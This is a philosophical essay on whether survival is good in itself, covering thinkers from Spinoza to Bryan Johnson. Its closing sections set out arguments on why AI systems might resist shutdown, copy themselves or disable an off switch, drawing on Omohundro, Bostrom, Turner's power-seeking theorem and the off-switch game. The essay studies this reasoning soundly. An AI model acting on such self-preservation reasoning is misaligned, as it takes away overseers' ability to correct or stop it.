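The word "infinite" also has strange consequences for gambles. Suppose a civilisation can choose between a guaranteed trillion years of further evolution, followed by extinction, and a one-in-a-million chance of evolution that never ends, with extinction tomorrow if the gamble fails. If only infinite continuation counts, it should gamble. Someone who finds this absurd, as Vidal might, has to give some value to a trillion years and then say how much endless evolution is worth in comparison.

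### Living matter

Michael Mautner, a chemist who studies whether organisms could live on material from asteroids, wants life that reproduces through genes and proteins to survive. In *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space* (2009), he defends valuing this life, which he calls "biotic ethics", and spreading as much of it as possible through the universe, which he calls "panbiotic ethics". He considers actions that secure life good, actions that threaten it evil, and self-extinction "the ultimate evil".

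Mautner bases part of his argument on a principle from physics, that two things are identical if we can observe no difference between them. All organisms act as if they were pursuing survival and propagation, so he concludes that this is their effective purpose, and that we share it because we are alive. But a river acts as if it were trying to reach the sea, and few people would conclude that it has a purpose. Mautner admits that all ethics are subjective, and offers the science as support for a choice that people still have to make.

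He is more precise than the others about what to maximise. He measures life by its mass, added up over the time it exists:

amount of life = ∫ *B*(*t*) d*t*

where *B*(*t*) is the total biomass at time *t*, and the result is in kilogram-years. By his estimate, the carbon-rich asteroids could supply 6 × 10²⁰ kg of biomass. If that lasted for the five billion years the Sun has left, the total would be 3 × 10³⁰ kilogram-years. Alternatively, if each person needed 100,000 kg of supporting biomass, the asteroids could sustain about six thousand trillion people.

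By this measure, a population scores the same as one 10,000 times as large that lasts 1/10,000 as long. Mautner notes that a wasteful population could exhaust life in the Solar System within half a million years, whereas smaller populations could last for five billion. He says it seems preferable for life to last as long as possible, but his formula doesn't include that preference. The formula also counts a kilogram of bacteria the same as a kilogram of human being. He allows that the quality of life matters and that we may wish to maximise conscious life, though he says that enjoying life can also motivate living things to continue it.

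He writes that a danger to all life is an infinite risk, so biotic ethics "cannot accept even a small danger to all Life". Yet he also calculates that the universe could hold at most about 3 × 10⁵⁹ kilogram-years of life, so by his own measure the loss would be finite. People also can't avoid every small danger to all life, because both staying on Earth and leaving it are dangerous. He wants to begin by sending microbes to a few hundred young solar systems, so that life would continue if it ended here.

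Mautner would accept radical changes to human beings, including photosynthetic organs and brains connected to computers, as long as their genes lived on in their descendants. But he thinks that replacing humans with robots would eliminate biological life, and that control should therefore stay with biological brains, which have an interest in perpetuating that life. Turchin would see a galaxy full of his immortals running on computers as a triumph, but Mautner would see it as the ultimate evil if no organisms were left. Burhoe could accept it, since he was willing to count thinking machines as a new form of life.

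### Everything that exists

The philosopher Luciano Floridi (1999), in *Information ethics*, proposed that being is more fundamental than life. On his view, every entity, including a stone or a book, has an "initial, overridable, equal right to exist" and to develop in a way that suits its nature. He called the right to go on existing "Spinozian", after Baruch Spinoza, who held that each thing strives to persevere in its being.

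Floridi treats every entity as an information object, a bundle of properties and ways of behaving. In *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*, he illustrates this with a chess pawn. If a player loses the wooden piece, she can put a cork on its square and the game continues, because the cork's position and the rules for moving it make it a pawn. The infosphere is the whole environment of such objects. Floridi regards any loss of form, pattern or content in the infosphere as evil. He calls this loss entropy, though it is different from the entropy that physicists measure.

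Floridi argues that mere existence has moral worth by imagining a woman called Mary and removing her properties one by one. Immanuel Kant thought that only rational beings have intrinsic worth, but most people would still treat Mary with some respect if she had lost her reason, or even her brain. Floridi asks why, if rationality isn't required, we should stop at life and exclude everything else that exists. But the case doesn't support extending moral worth that far, because people may respect Mary's body for who she was or for what it means to her family, and neither reason applies to a random stone.

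His theory has four moral laws, in order of increasing value:

- We ought not to cause entropy in the infosphere.
- We ought to prevent it.
- We ought to remove it.
- We ought to promote the welfare of information by extending, improving and enriching the infosphere.

Floridi ranks improvement above preservation, and someone who only keeps things as they are has done the least he asks. Persistence is one of 27 entries on his tentative list of what makes the infosphere flourish. Another is being up to date, which he says is as much about deleting information as about adding it. His example is an American law that bars credit reports from including arrest records more than seven years old. So destroying information can be good, and Floridi counts a loss as evil when it harms the infosphere as a whole.

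Floridi also gives some entities more dignity than others. Human beings and any other responsible agents rank highest, because they can understand the infosphere and deliberately improve it. He also says that torturing an innocent child is wrong whatever happens afterwards. Someone who only wanted as many things as possible to go on existing might have to disagree if the torture saved enough of them. Floridi believes that existence is good in itself, but not that it is the only good or the highest one.

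### "Don't Die"

The American entrepreneur Bryan Johnson is probably the best-known living advocate of survival. He became famous for trying to slow his own ageing with frequent medical tests and experiments, including blood plasma transfusions. At a conference in July 2023, he listed four principles: "Don't die", "Don't kill each other", "Don't destroy the planet" and "Don't underestimate aligning with AI" (Fortune, 2023).

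The first two principles can conflict. For the two shipwrecked people with one plank, "Don't die" is a reason to take the plank and "Don't kill each other" is a reason not to push the other person off it. Johnson told Fortune (2024) that his own mortality was beside the point and that he wanted to make death optional for the people he loves. But if death is optional, people may choose it, and someone who believed that existence came before everything else would have reason to object. Goertzel would not have that reason, because he thought it wrong to impose immortality on people.

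Johnson's reasons resemble the ones Turchin and Joslyn gave in 1989. In an interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, which Mind Matters described in *Podcast Guest Claims He Won't Die, Says We're Creating God With AI* (2025), he called "Don't die" "the most fundamental of all human desires". He said religions had to make up stories to satisfy it, but now it was "technically, potentially possible". This is a claim about what people want, and someone could want to live more than anything else because she needs to be alive to have the rest.

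In 2025 Johnson announced, "I am building a religion." According to The American Spectator's *Don't Drink the Kool-Aid*, a hostile opinion piece, he promised that it would save the human race and bring "an existence more spectacular than we can imagine". Religion Watch's *On/File* describes his plans for groups modelled partly on Alcoholics Anonymous, with opening rituals, mantras and sessions in which people apologise to their bodies for harming them. The body is divine in this religion, and members may keep their existing faiths. Heylighen and Turchin, by contrast, hoped to save the organisation of the mind and let the body go. Johnson's promise of a spectacular existence suggests that he wants people to live well, not merely to last.

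He presents the creed as an answer to AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In a post that BroBible quotes in *Tech Multimillionaire Who Is Trying To Live Forever*, he wrote that humanity risks extinction without "a unifying framework to solve human alignment and AI alignment". When MIT Technology Review asked how he would ensure that AI models protect human life, he said that he was talking to many AI researchers, and that people could instil in communities of AIs "values of conflict resolution" that do not end in the death of a human, an AI or the planet.

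That answer describes the values he would like AI systems to have, but the difficult part of alignment is getting them to have any particular values reliably. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar complaint about the interview. As Marcus wrote in *Technology Review jumps the shark*, it contained no discussion of how a new religion would do anything substantial about the risks of superintelligent AI. Johnson's answer also protects humans and AIs without ranking them. If an AI system were about to kill someone and people could stop it only by deleting it, a rule against the death of either would not tell them what to do. (Even a rule that put humans first might not be a safe goal to give an AI.)

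Of all these thinkers, Mautner comes closest to the survival-only view.

| Thinker | What should persist | For how long | Only good or chief good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin and Joslyn | The organisation of individual minds, especially their creativity | Without end | Chief good, though partly as a means to further evolution |
| Heylighen, Joslyn and Turchin | Evolution, and our genes and memes within it | No set limit | Chief good, with growth included in it |
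| Burhoe | The whole living system | The long run, with no set limit | Chief good, held tentatively |
| Vidal | The evolutionary process | Infinitely | Chief good, alongside progress |
| Mautner | Life based on genes and proteins | As long as possible | Chief good, and nearly the only one |
| Floridi | Every information object, and the infosphere | No set limit | Neither, since flourishing ranks higher |
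| Johnson | People, and also AIs and the planet | Indefinitely | Chief good, though he also wants death to be optional |

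## Is survival good in itself?

All organisms act as if they were pursuing survival, and Mautner inferred from this that life has a purpose. Johnson defends "Don't die" as the most basic human desire. Both start from what living things aim at and conclude that it is worth having. The philosopher Baruch Spinoza made a similar but far more careful argument in the seventeenth century.

### What everything strives for

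Spinoza wrote the *Ethics* (1677) like a geometry book, with definitions, propositions and proofs. His argument spans two parts of the book and goes roughly as follows.

1. Only an external cause can destroy a thing.
2. Therefore each thing strives, as far as it can by its own power, to persevere in its being.
3. Reason demands nothing contrary to nature, and it would be contrary to nature for people not to seek their own advantage.
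4. Therefore reason demands that people try to preserve their own being.

Spinoza wrote that nobody tries to preserve their being for the sake of anything else, which sounds like the claim that survival is a final good.

A lit candle and a time bomb both seem to destroy themselves, so Spinoza's claim that only external causes destroy things isn't obviously true. Even if he was right, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Psychological Theory* (2001) points out that a thing which never strives to destroy itself might still strive for something other than survival. "Striving to persevere" could be read as a kind of inertia, where a thing stays as it is until something disturbs it, but this describes people poorly because they go to great trouble to change their state.

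The step from nature to reason also has a gap. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Benedict De Spinoza*, Spinoza relied here on the principle that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. If people can't help seeking their own survival, then reason can't require them to stop, but it doesn't follow that reason requires them to continue. Similarly, a man who has jumped off a wall can't help falling, but reason doesn't require him to fall.

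Spinoza thought that striving for a thing makes it good in one sense. He wrote that "we judge something to be good because we strive for it", and that the same music can be good for a melancholy person, bad for a mourner and neither for a deaf person. But on this account money is good for a greedy man in the same way survival is good for most people, so survival has no special rank. It also wouldn't be good for a person who had stopped wanting it. Spinoza denied that anyone's own nature could make them stop wanting to survive. He said that external causes overcome people who kill themselves, as when a tyrant ordered the philosopher Seneca to open his veins. This claim is hard to test because he could blame any counterexample on an external cause.

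The best reply on Spinoza's behalf is that he distinguished what people want from what is good for them. He called something good if we know that it brings us closer to a model of human nature that we set before ourselves. That gives him a standard for criticising the greedy man, but the model does not include a long life. Spinoza said that the mind's highest good is knowledge of God, by which he meant nature as a whole, and that nothing is more perfect for having existed longer. He identified the mind's striving to persevere with its effort to understand, so a mind that lasted for a century but understood nothing would have kept little of what he wanted to preserve. His ideal person, the "free man", thinks of death less than of anything else and would not deceive anyone even to escape immediate death.

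### What selection keeps

Heylighen, Joslyn and Turchin called survival the primary value because natural selection keeps what survives. A broader form of their argument starts from human desires, which selection shaped by keeping those that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. On this view, love, curiosity and the fear of heights all exist because they once served this purpose, so survival is the value underlying all the others.

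The claim that survival lies "beneath" our other values could mean that it explains why we have them or that it justifies them. People like sweet things because sugar gave their ancestors energy. Yet someone who orders a diet cola hasn't misunderstood what she wants, and learning this history would give her no reason to switch to the sugared kind. Parental love may have evolved because it helped genes spread, but few parents love their children for the sake of their genes. Selection explains why people have these desires, but it doesn't follow that people want, or ought to want, whatever those desires were selected for.

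David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. "Selection keeps what survives" is a statement about what is, and people who accept it can disagree about whether survival is worth anything. The commentator Angus Kennedy (2012) made a similar point in *A braindead approach to free will*, a hostile review of a book on the evolution of culture, where he wrote that survival "just doesn't mean anything. Not in itself". His example was the American "preppers" who had got ready for the end of the world, and who would still have had to choose what kind of society to build after it. Kennedy asserted more than he argued, but the example is fair, because surviving would not have settled that choice.

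Selection doesn't even favor the survival of organisms, except as a way of spreading their genes. Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die within weeks, and selection made them that way. If we ought to value whatever selection favors, men ought to donate to as many sperm banks as they can.

Some evolutionary ethicists have tried to cross Hume's gap. Robert Richards argued in 1986 that evolution has made human beings care about the good of their community, and that they therefore ought to promote it. He compared this to seeing lightning and saying that there ought to be thunder. But the "ought" about thunder expresses an expectation, not a moral obligation. Moreover, the duty Richards hoped to derive is to the community, and it can require people to die for it.

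A better reply for evolutionary ethicists is that nobody else has crossed the gap either. Someone who thinks happiness is good in itself can't derive this from facts about happiness, and every chain of reasons has to stop somewhere. This is true, so the selection argument's failure doesn't show that survival is worthless. But survival is then in the same position as happiness, knowledge and everything else people have called good for its own sake, and the way to choose between them is to see what someone pursuing each one should do in particular cases.

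### What every value depends on

Ayn Rand thought she could avoid the problem by asking what makes values possible at all. In her essay "The Objectivist Ethics", she quoted her fictional hero John Galt, who says that it is only "the concept of 'Life' that makes the concept of 'Value' possible".

1. Only living things face the alternative of existing or not existing, and have to act in particular ways to stay in existence.
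2. Things can be good or bad only for something that faces this alternative.
3. Therefore nothing would have value if nothing were alive.
4. Therefore each living thing's own life is its ultimate value.

To support the claim about what can be benefited or harmed, Rand imagined an immortal robot that moves and acts but can't be damaged or changed. She thought it couldn't have values because it would have "nothing to gain or to lose".

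The philosopher Robert Nozick replied in 1971 by asking whether someone could program a machine to value states of affairs that don't affect it, according to *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015), a Conjectures and Refutations blog post defending Rand. Suppose the robot's builders design it to look after a forest. A wildfire couldn't hurt the robot, but it would be disastrous for the robot's goal. An article from IEET, a technology think tank, goes further, arguing that an indestructible robot with human abilities would have plenty of motivation to do great things.

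Check Your Premises, a blog on Rand's philosophy, quotes two more objections from an encyclopedia entry on her. One is that real robots can break down because of their own actions, so by Rand's standard they could have values without being alive. The other is that someone could accept that all value depends on life and still regard their own survival as a means to something else, such as a life devoted to the glory of God.

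Defenders of Rand might answer that the forest robot only carries out its builders' wishes and has no stake of its own. That is a reasonable doubt about the robot, but people also care about things that can't affect their survival. A dying woman may hope her village will prosper after she is gone, and it would be strange to tell her that the village's future can't matter to her.

The inference from "nothing would have value without life" to "life is the ultimate value" is weaker still. Every good that humans have ever enjoyed depended on oxygen, but nobody thinks oxygen is the final good. The same reasoning would also make life the ultimate evil, since every evil depends on life too, as torture, for example, requires a living victim.

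People sometimes also use the precondition argument to show that a lifeless world couldn't be better than ours. The philosopher David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more conscious life. Noonan (2013), in *The Life-Value of Death*, objects that "better" and "worse" require conscious beings, so Benatar contradicts himself by preferring a universe in which nothing could be better or worse. But Benatar makes the comparison from a world that does contain conscious beings. Anyone can judge that an empty house is better than a burning house with a family trapped inside, even though nobody is in the empty house to appreciate it.

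Rand's argument also has little bearing on the survival of anything larger than a person. The philosopher Michael Huemer set it out in numbered steps, adding the premises she had left unstated (Huemer, in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*). The first step is that value is "agent-relative", meaning that things are good for particular agents and not simply good. Someone who thinks that the survival of humanity is good, and not only good for somebody, will reject that step.

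Douglas Den Uyl and Douglas Rasmussen offered the most careful defense of Rand in a 1978 article replying to Nozick. They argued that a living thing must be alive as some particular kind of thing, so a human being's ultimate end is life as a human being. In Cato Unbound's *Neither Stoicist Nor Putnam-Wittgensteinian* (2010), Rasmussen describes this as a "life-based approach to natural teleology", a theory in which living things have ends by nature, and he agrees with another contributor that we should understand happiness objectively. This is more attractive than bare survival, but the meaning of "life" has changed. Rand's premises are about staying in existence, which a successful thief can do as well as a saint, while the conclusion is now about living well. Rand may have preferred this conclusion anyway, since she had Galt say that "achieving life is not the equivalent of avoiding death".

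### Why there should be people in the future

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued for the survival of humanity in particular. As Torres (2025) summarises in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Jonas reasoned that human beings are the only known creatures that can take moral responsibility for what they do. They are therefore the "foothold for a moral universe in the physical world", and if they disappeared, the moral universe would disappear with them. Jonas thought this would be extremely bad, and derived from it a new duty to do nothing that would destroy "the future possibility of such life".

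It is hard to say whom we would wrong by breaking this duty. Torres defends an equivalence view, on which extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On this view, if everyone freely decided not to have children and the last people died peacefully in old age, there would be nothing to regret. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", but his reason was the lost happiness of the people who would otherwise have lived. Jonas did not base the duty on that happiness.

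Jonas's duty can also look like an elaborate version of the precondition argument. In a world without responsible beings, nobody breaks promises or neglects children, so nobody is failing to do anything they should. A town needs firefighters because it has fires, but it would be odd to start fires so that there could be firefighters, and it isn't clear why responsibility should be different.

Jonas answered that we owe the duty to the idea of humanity rather than to future individuals, and that this idea requires human beings in the world to embody it. He based this on the claim that a world in which some things have purposes is better than one in which nothing does, and that responsible beings are the highest form purpose has taken. He later admitted that he could recommend this claim to thoughtful people but could not prove it. Accepting the claim gives people a reason to prevent even a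 peaceful extinction, but the rest of his argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already accept it.

Jonas's conclusion would also not satisfy anyone who wanted survival at all costs. By "such life" he meant genuine human life, which includes the freedom to act responsibly. If a government kept humanity alive for a million years by drugging everyone into contented obedience, he would have said it had destroyed what it was supposed to protect.

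### Misery that lasts

None of these arguments shows that survival is the only good or the highest one. Someone could still believe this without an argument, as many people believe that pain is bad, but then the belief has to be plausible when we apply it to cases.

Suppose that humanity will survive for another million years if we do nothing, but that nearly everyone will live in agony and nothing can ever improve. Someone who holds the survival-only view has to prefer this to a painless extinction next year. Mogensen writes that any minimally plausible moral outlook must allow that extinction would be better if a high enough proportion of future lives would be very horrible. The usual answer is that things might improve as long as people survive. In practice that is a good reason for caution, because people are bad at predicting even the next century. But it treats survival as a means to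 a better future, which this example rules out.

Real decisions are more like gambles. Mogensen observes that things can go only so badly in a world without people, because in one or two billion years the brightening Sun will boil the seas and animal suffering will end. If people survive, they might spread suffering to other planets and make it last much longer. Suppose that survival has a 60% chance of leading to a future worth +100 and a 40% chance of leading to one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. Survival has an expected value of +20, but a cautious person might still decline the gamble. Someone who values only survival wouldn't see a gamble, because she would count both futures as equally good if they lasted equally long.

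### Success with nobody there

One could object that the case of lasting misery shows only that suffering is bad, and that survival could still be the one positive good. A case without suffering is therefore a better test. Bostrom supplied one in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), where he asked what would happen if future minds competed without limit.

Bostrom imagined people who have moved their minds onto computers and can copy them or alter them piece by piece. Such a mind might work more efficiently if it handed its arithmetic, and later its planning and perception, to specialised modules. Minds that handed over more would outcompete those that handed over less. If consciousness depended on an inefficient way of organising a mind, it would gradually disappear. Play, art and friendship might disappear too, if they had survived in humans partly because they signalled fitness and there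 were now more efficient ways to signal it. The resulting civilisation could be far more intricate than ours, growing steadily and in no danger of collapse, but contain nobody whose welfare mattered.

This civilisation contains no misery, and it persists better than we do. If the final good is the survival of evolution, or of complex organisation, then it is a great success, and Heylighen and Vidal would have trouble explaining what is wrong with it without appealing to something other than persistence. A defender of survival could answer that conscious beings are what should survive. Most people would agree, but anyone who gives this answer has chosen what should survive by asking what is valuable about it, and so already recognises a good other than survival.

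We don't know whether competition would eliminate consciousness. Consciousness may come with any sufficiently intelligent way of processing information, in which case Bostrom's civilisation is impossible. But the argument from selection fails if the future he described is even conceivable, because things in it survive by being fit while everything worth having dies out. Bostrom wanted to prevent that future, and suggested that doing so would take a single authority strong enough to restrain the competition.

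### Dying for something

People admire those who die for others. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save five friends acts irrationally if each person's final good is their own survival. If the final good is survival in general, he does the right thing, because five people live and one dies.

The general version has more difficulty with people who die without saving anyone. A dissident who is executed because she won't publicly denounce her beliefs shortens her own life without lengthening anyone else's. Spinoza's free man would also die rather than save himself by lying. Spinoza argued that if reason advised one person to lie in such a case, it would advise everyone to, and then people could have no reliable agreements or common laws. Such agreements and laws help people survive together, so a survivalist might accept a rule against lying. But the survivalist would still have to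 say that the dissident made a mistake if nobody else's trust depended on her choice.

A survivalist can reply that admiration proves nothing, since people have admired many pointless deaths. Some admired deaths were pointless, but it is a strong claim that everyone who ever chose death over betrayal was wrong to do so unless it saved a life.

Noonan explains the value of self-sacrifice without treating survival as basic. He thinks life is good because people enjoy using their capacities to think, create, feel and form relationships, which they can do only with the support of nature and other people. Someone who understands this sees herself as a member of a larger whole, and may judge that her death would allow more of these goods to develop than it would destroy. On this view, her death is a sacrifice because she gives up a valuable life that she would have enjoyed, not just more time alive.

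### Whether an endless life would be worth having

Bernard Williams, who thought immortality would be undesirable, took his example from a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos drinks an elixir that keeps her alive at the age of 42 for three hundred years. By then she has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything, and she refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

Williams thought her boredom was no accident. He distinguished desires that depend on our being alive, such as wanting dinner if we are going to be here this evening, from categorical desires, which give us a reason to go on living, such as wanting to finish a book or see our children grow up. Someone who lives for ever with a fixed character will eventually have done everything a person with that character could care about. If her character changes enough to give her new interests, it is unclear why she should look forward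 to that life now, since it would satisfy the desires of someone very unlike her.

John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that Williams had overlooked how many pleasures are repeatable. Some are used up once we have had them, such as climbing a mountain to prove to yourself that you can. But people go back to good food, music, sex and prayer throughout their lives without exhausting them, and an immortal could enjoy a varied mixture of them. Fischer also thought that gradual changes of character were no more of a threat to an endless life than to an ordinary one. A girl of 15 has reason to hope that she will live to be 70, even though by then she may care about few of the things that excite her now.

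Fischer seems to have the stronger argument. One bored woman in a play doesn't show that everyone would get bored, and an immortal who did might recover after a century or two. Yet his defense doesn't support the survival-only view. He argued that an endless life could be good because its pleasures need not run out, so if they did, he would have no reason left to recommend it. Williams and Fischer disagreed about whether good things would last forever, but both assumed that survival without them would be pointless.

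A similar doubt arises about the human species. Mogensen discusses perfectionism, the view that excellence is good in itself, and suggests that we may judge achievements by their average quality rather than their total. His example is Francis Ford Coppola's film career, which would arguably have been a greater achievement if it had ended by 1980, after *The Godfather* and *Apocalypse Now*. The first ascent of a mountain is also worth more than the thousandth, so if the number of great things to do is limited, a long enough history will consist mostly of repetition. A perfectionist might then want humanity's history to be short and glorious, like the life of Achilles. This seems a bad reason to let a species die out, since its later members could be perfectly happy, but it shows that additional survival could count as a loss under a serious theory of value.

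### Survival as one good among several

Frick's view, that humanity has final value and we should respond by sustaining it, is much easier to defend than the survival-only view. According to Mogensen, Frick locates this value in humanity's unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. This would explain why most people want humanity to continue indefinitely but don't want as many people as possible alive at any one time. People feel similarly about great paintings, which they want to last but see no need to multiply.

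Frick wanted a reason to prevent extinction that didn't depend on a duty to create happy people. Many philosophers think there is no such duty, and that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. This principle, called neutrality, causes trouble for his view. The problem appears when we compare three outcomes, using numbers for how well each person's life goes.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben |
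|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Never born |
| B | 12 | 50 |
| C | 10 | 60 |

C is A with Ben added, so by neutrality C is not better than A. C is better than B, if we assume that Ben's extra 10 outweighs the 2 that Ann loses. If B were better than A, then C would also be better than A, which neutrality rules out. So B is not better than A, even though Ann is better off in B. The only other change is the addition of Ben, which was supposed to be neutral but must offset Ann's gain.

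The philosopher John Broome called this the "greediness" of neutrality, and Mogensen applies it to extinction. If humanity survives, billions of new people will exist. Even if humanity's survival is valuable, adding these people could cancel out that value, just as adding Ben cancelled out Ann's gain, so we can't conclude that survival would be better overall. Frick could reply that his claim is about how we should respond to something valuable, not which outcome is best. A person can have a reason to keep a promise without first showing that keeping it will make the world better. Mogensen accepts that these are different kinds of claim and that how they fit together is an open question.

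Mogensen also doubts that humanity deserves this kind of protection. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose conservatism about valuable things resembles Frick's, held that we should conserve only what is valuable on the whole, so an unjust institution isn't worth keeping just because it has some good features. Human beings are capable of profound evil, and Nozick wrote in 1989 that humanity had lost its "worthy status" through the Holocaust and that its end would therefore no longer be a special tragedy. People who care about conserving valuable things should also care about other species, and human activity has raised extinction rates over the last 500 years to at least the level of the five great mass extinctions. Mogensen concludes that such conservatism supports the survival of humanity less than its defenders have claimed.

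Nozick's verdict seems too harsh, because it condemns a species, including people not yet born, for what some of its members did. Frick would also want to keep humanity's capacity to recognise its crimes and stop committing them. But Cohen's condition is surely right, and it limits what Frick's view can support. Frick thinks we should want humanity to last because it is valuable, so its value has to come from something other than its lasting. If humanity permanently lost its capacities for thought, feeling and goodness, his view would give us no reason to want it to last.

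### Is survival even the right question?

In *Beyond Survival* (Urbanomic), the philosopher Peter Wolfendale objects to framing questions about the future in terms of survival, as many of these discussions do. He lists questions that invite drastic answers, such as how we will survive climate change (perhaps by abandoning the Earth) and how we will survive competition with artificial superintelligence (perhaps by enslaving it). He suggests that this framing distorts our thinking about how to answer such questions, and that the same thing happens when we ask about the survival of nations, companies, families and individuals.

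Someone who asks only how humanity can outlast a superintelligent rival will treat the rival as an enemy, and may never consider whether the two could live together or whether enslaving the rival would be wrong. Højme (2019) raises a related worry in *Whose Survival?*. He argues that transhumanists' claim to be concerned for all of humanity doesn't match the practical implications of their universal notion of "humanity". For instance, a plan to abandon the Earth might save the species but leave almost everyone behind.

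Wolfendale's wider philosophy suggests another reason not to make survival the aim. In *The Revenge of Reason*, Wolfendale (2026) describes reason as the ability to keep revising the rules by which we think and live, and connects this ability with freedom. A community that made survival its one fixed purpose could no longer revise its most important rule. Defenders of survival can answer that a community must survive to improve its purposes. They would be right, but they would then be valuing survival for the sake of those improvements.

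## How does wanting survival for its own sake differ from wanting it as a means?

An agent can have strong reasons to survive without valuing survival for its own sake, because most things it might want are easier to get if it is still around to work for them. Researchers who worry that AI systems will resist shutdown usually have this instrumental motive in mind.

### Why a chess robot would resist shutdown

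The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from changing unless designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. He called the tendencies "drives". Bostrom thought the word was misleading because most people have good reasons to fill out their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

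Omohundro's example was a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. A robot that is off plays no chess, so it should try to stay on. In the transcript of a 2008 lecture, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that a carelessly designed chess robot would also break into other machines to copy itself, and would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he allowed exceptions for systems with "perverse" goals, such as a system that wants to turn itself off, but thought these goals were irrelevant to most real systems.

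Bostrom generalised the argument in three steps.

1. An agent has a goal that extends some way into the future.
2. In many situations, the agent could make success more likely if it were still around.
3. So it has a reason to try to be around.

This is one case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals share some subgoals. Bostrom claimed only that such agents would care about their survival "to some degree" and under a wide range of conditions.

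*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that survival may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with all of them taken together. For example, an agent might want both to finish a report and to obey its supervisor. If the supervisor tells it to shut down, survival helps with the first goal and conflicts with the second. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has argued that randomly chosen desires would only bias an agent towards particular choices, not guarantee them. But the paper adds that no such bias is needed when a goal requires the agent itself to keep operating until a certain date, because an earlier shutdown sets that goal back by definition.

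### What Turner's theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, which are models made up of states, or possible situations, and rules for how an agent's actions lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave.

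Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any one of five states, including shutdown. If it cares only about its average reward over unlimited time, it will go to the state with the highest reward, however long that takes. Five different rewards can be assigned to these states in 120 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 24 of them. In the other 96, the best policy avoids shutdown, even though survival itself earns no reward. With 1,000 states, shutdown would be best in only one of every 1,000 assignments.

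The theorem covers much more complicated environments, including ones that involve chance. Roughly, if we shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many of the shuffled versions favor avoiding shutdown as favor shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. A player who walks into a ghost reaches the "game over" state, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favor avoiding the ghost, even if they are unrelated to the game's usual score.

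This result tells us less about the AI systems that people actually train.

- It applies to optimal policies, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments.
- It assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment.
- It counts all the shuffled reward functions equally, but designers don't choose rewards at random. (Turner and colleagues reply that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage a harmful pursuit of power.)
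- Nothing changes after shutdown in these models, so they leave out the possibility that a replacement will finish the agent's work.

In a later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli noted that trained agents may not be even close to optimal at earning reward. They extended the analysis to other kinds of decision-maker, including ones that learn from their environment. That makes the theory more relevant to real systems, but we would still have to find out what a particular system's goals are.

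Avoiding shutdown also need not involve taking power from people. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but said they did not yet understand formally when this would disempower anyone. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticizes them for suggesting the link "without extended argument". The criticism is fair, since an agent could avoid shutdown simply by being too useful to switch off.

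### Why a robot might leave its off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a case in which an agent has a positive reason to let people switch it off. A robot wants to do whatever is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once and bypass her off switch, turn itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off.

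Suppose a household robot is thinking of painting its owner's kitchen green. It believes there is a 60% chance she would like this, which would be worth +10 to her, and a 40% chance she would hate it, which would be worth −10. Doing nothing is worth 0.

- Painting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Turning itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she will stop the robot only if she would hate the result.

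The robot should wait, because its goal is to do what is good for her, and she will switch it off only if its plan is bad for her. Her decision also gives the robot information about the plan. A power cut would not, because it would be as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one. If the robot were certain that she would like green, it would gain nothing by waiting.

This reasoning depends on the owner being a good judge of her own interests. If she chooses wrongly half the time, waiting is worth only 1, and the robot does better by painting at once. A more confident robot should tolerate fewer mistakes from her. If it is 95% sure that she would like green, it should wait only if she chooses wrongly less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because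 the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) later found, similarly, that if the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

Designers can't solve the problem by making robots as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. The person's decision is the robot's only source of information in this game. If the robot could learn about her tastes in some other way, it might disable the switch first, find out what she likes, and then decide for itself. The argument also assumes that someone has built a robot that wants what is good for her, which may be the hardest part.

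### Adding survival to the goal

The philosopher Nick Land rejects the distinction between final and instrumental goals, but it makes a clear difference to what an agent chooses in simple cases. We can write an agent's utility, the quantity it tries to make as large as possible, as

*U = G + w × S*

where *G* is the chance that its task succeeds, *S* is the chance that it survives, and *w* is the weight it puts on survival for its own sake. An agent with *w* = 0 may still care about *S*, but only because of its effect on *G*.

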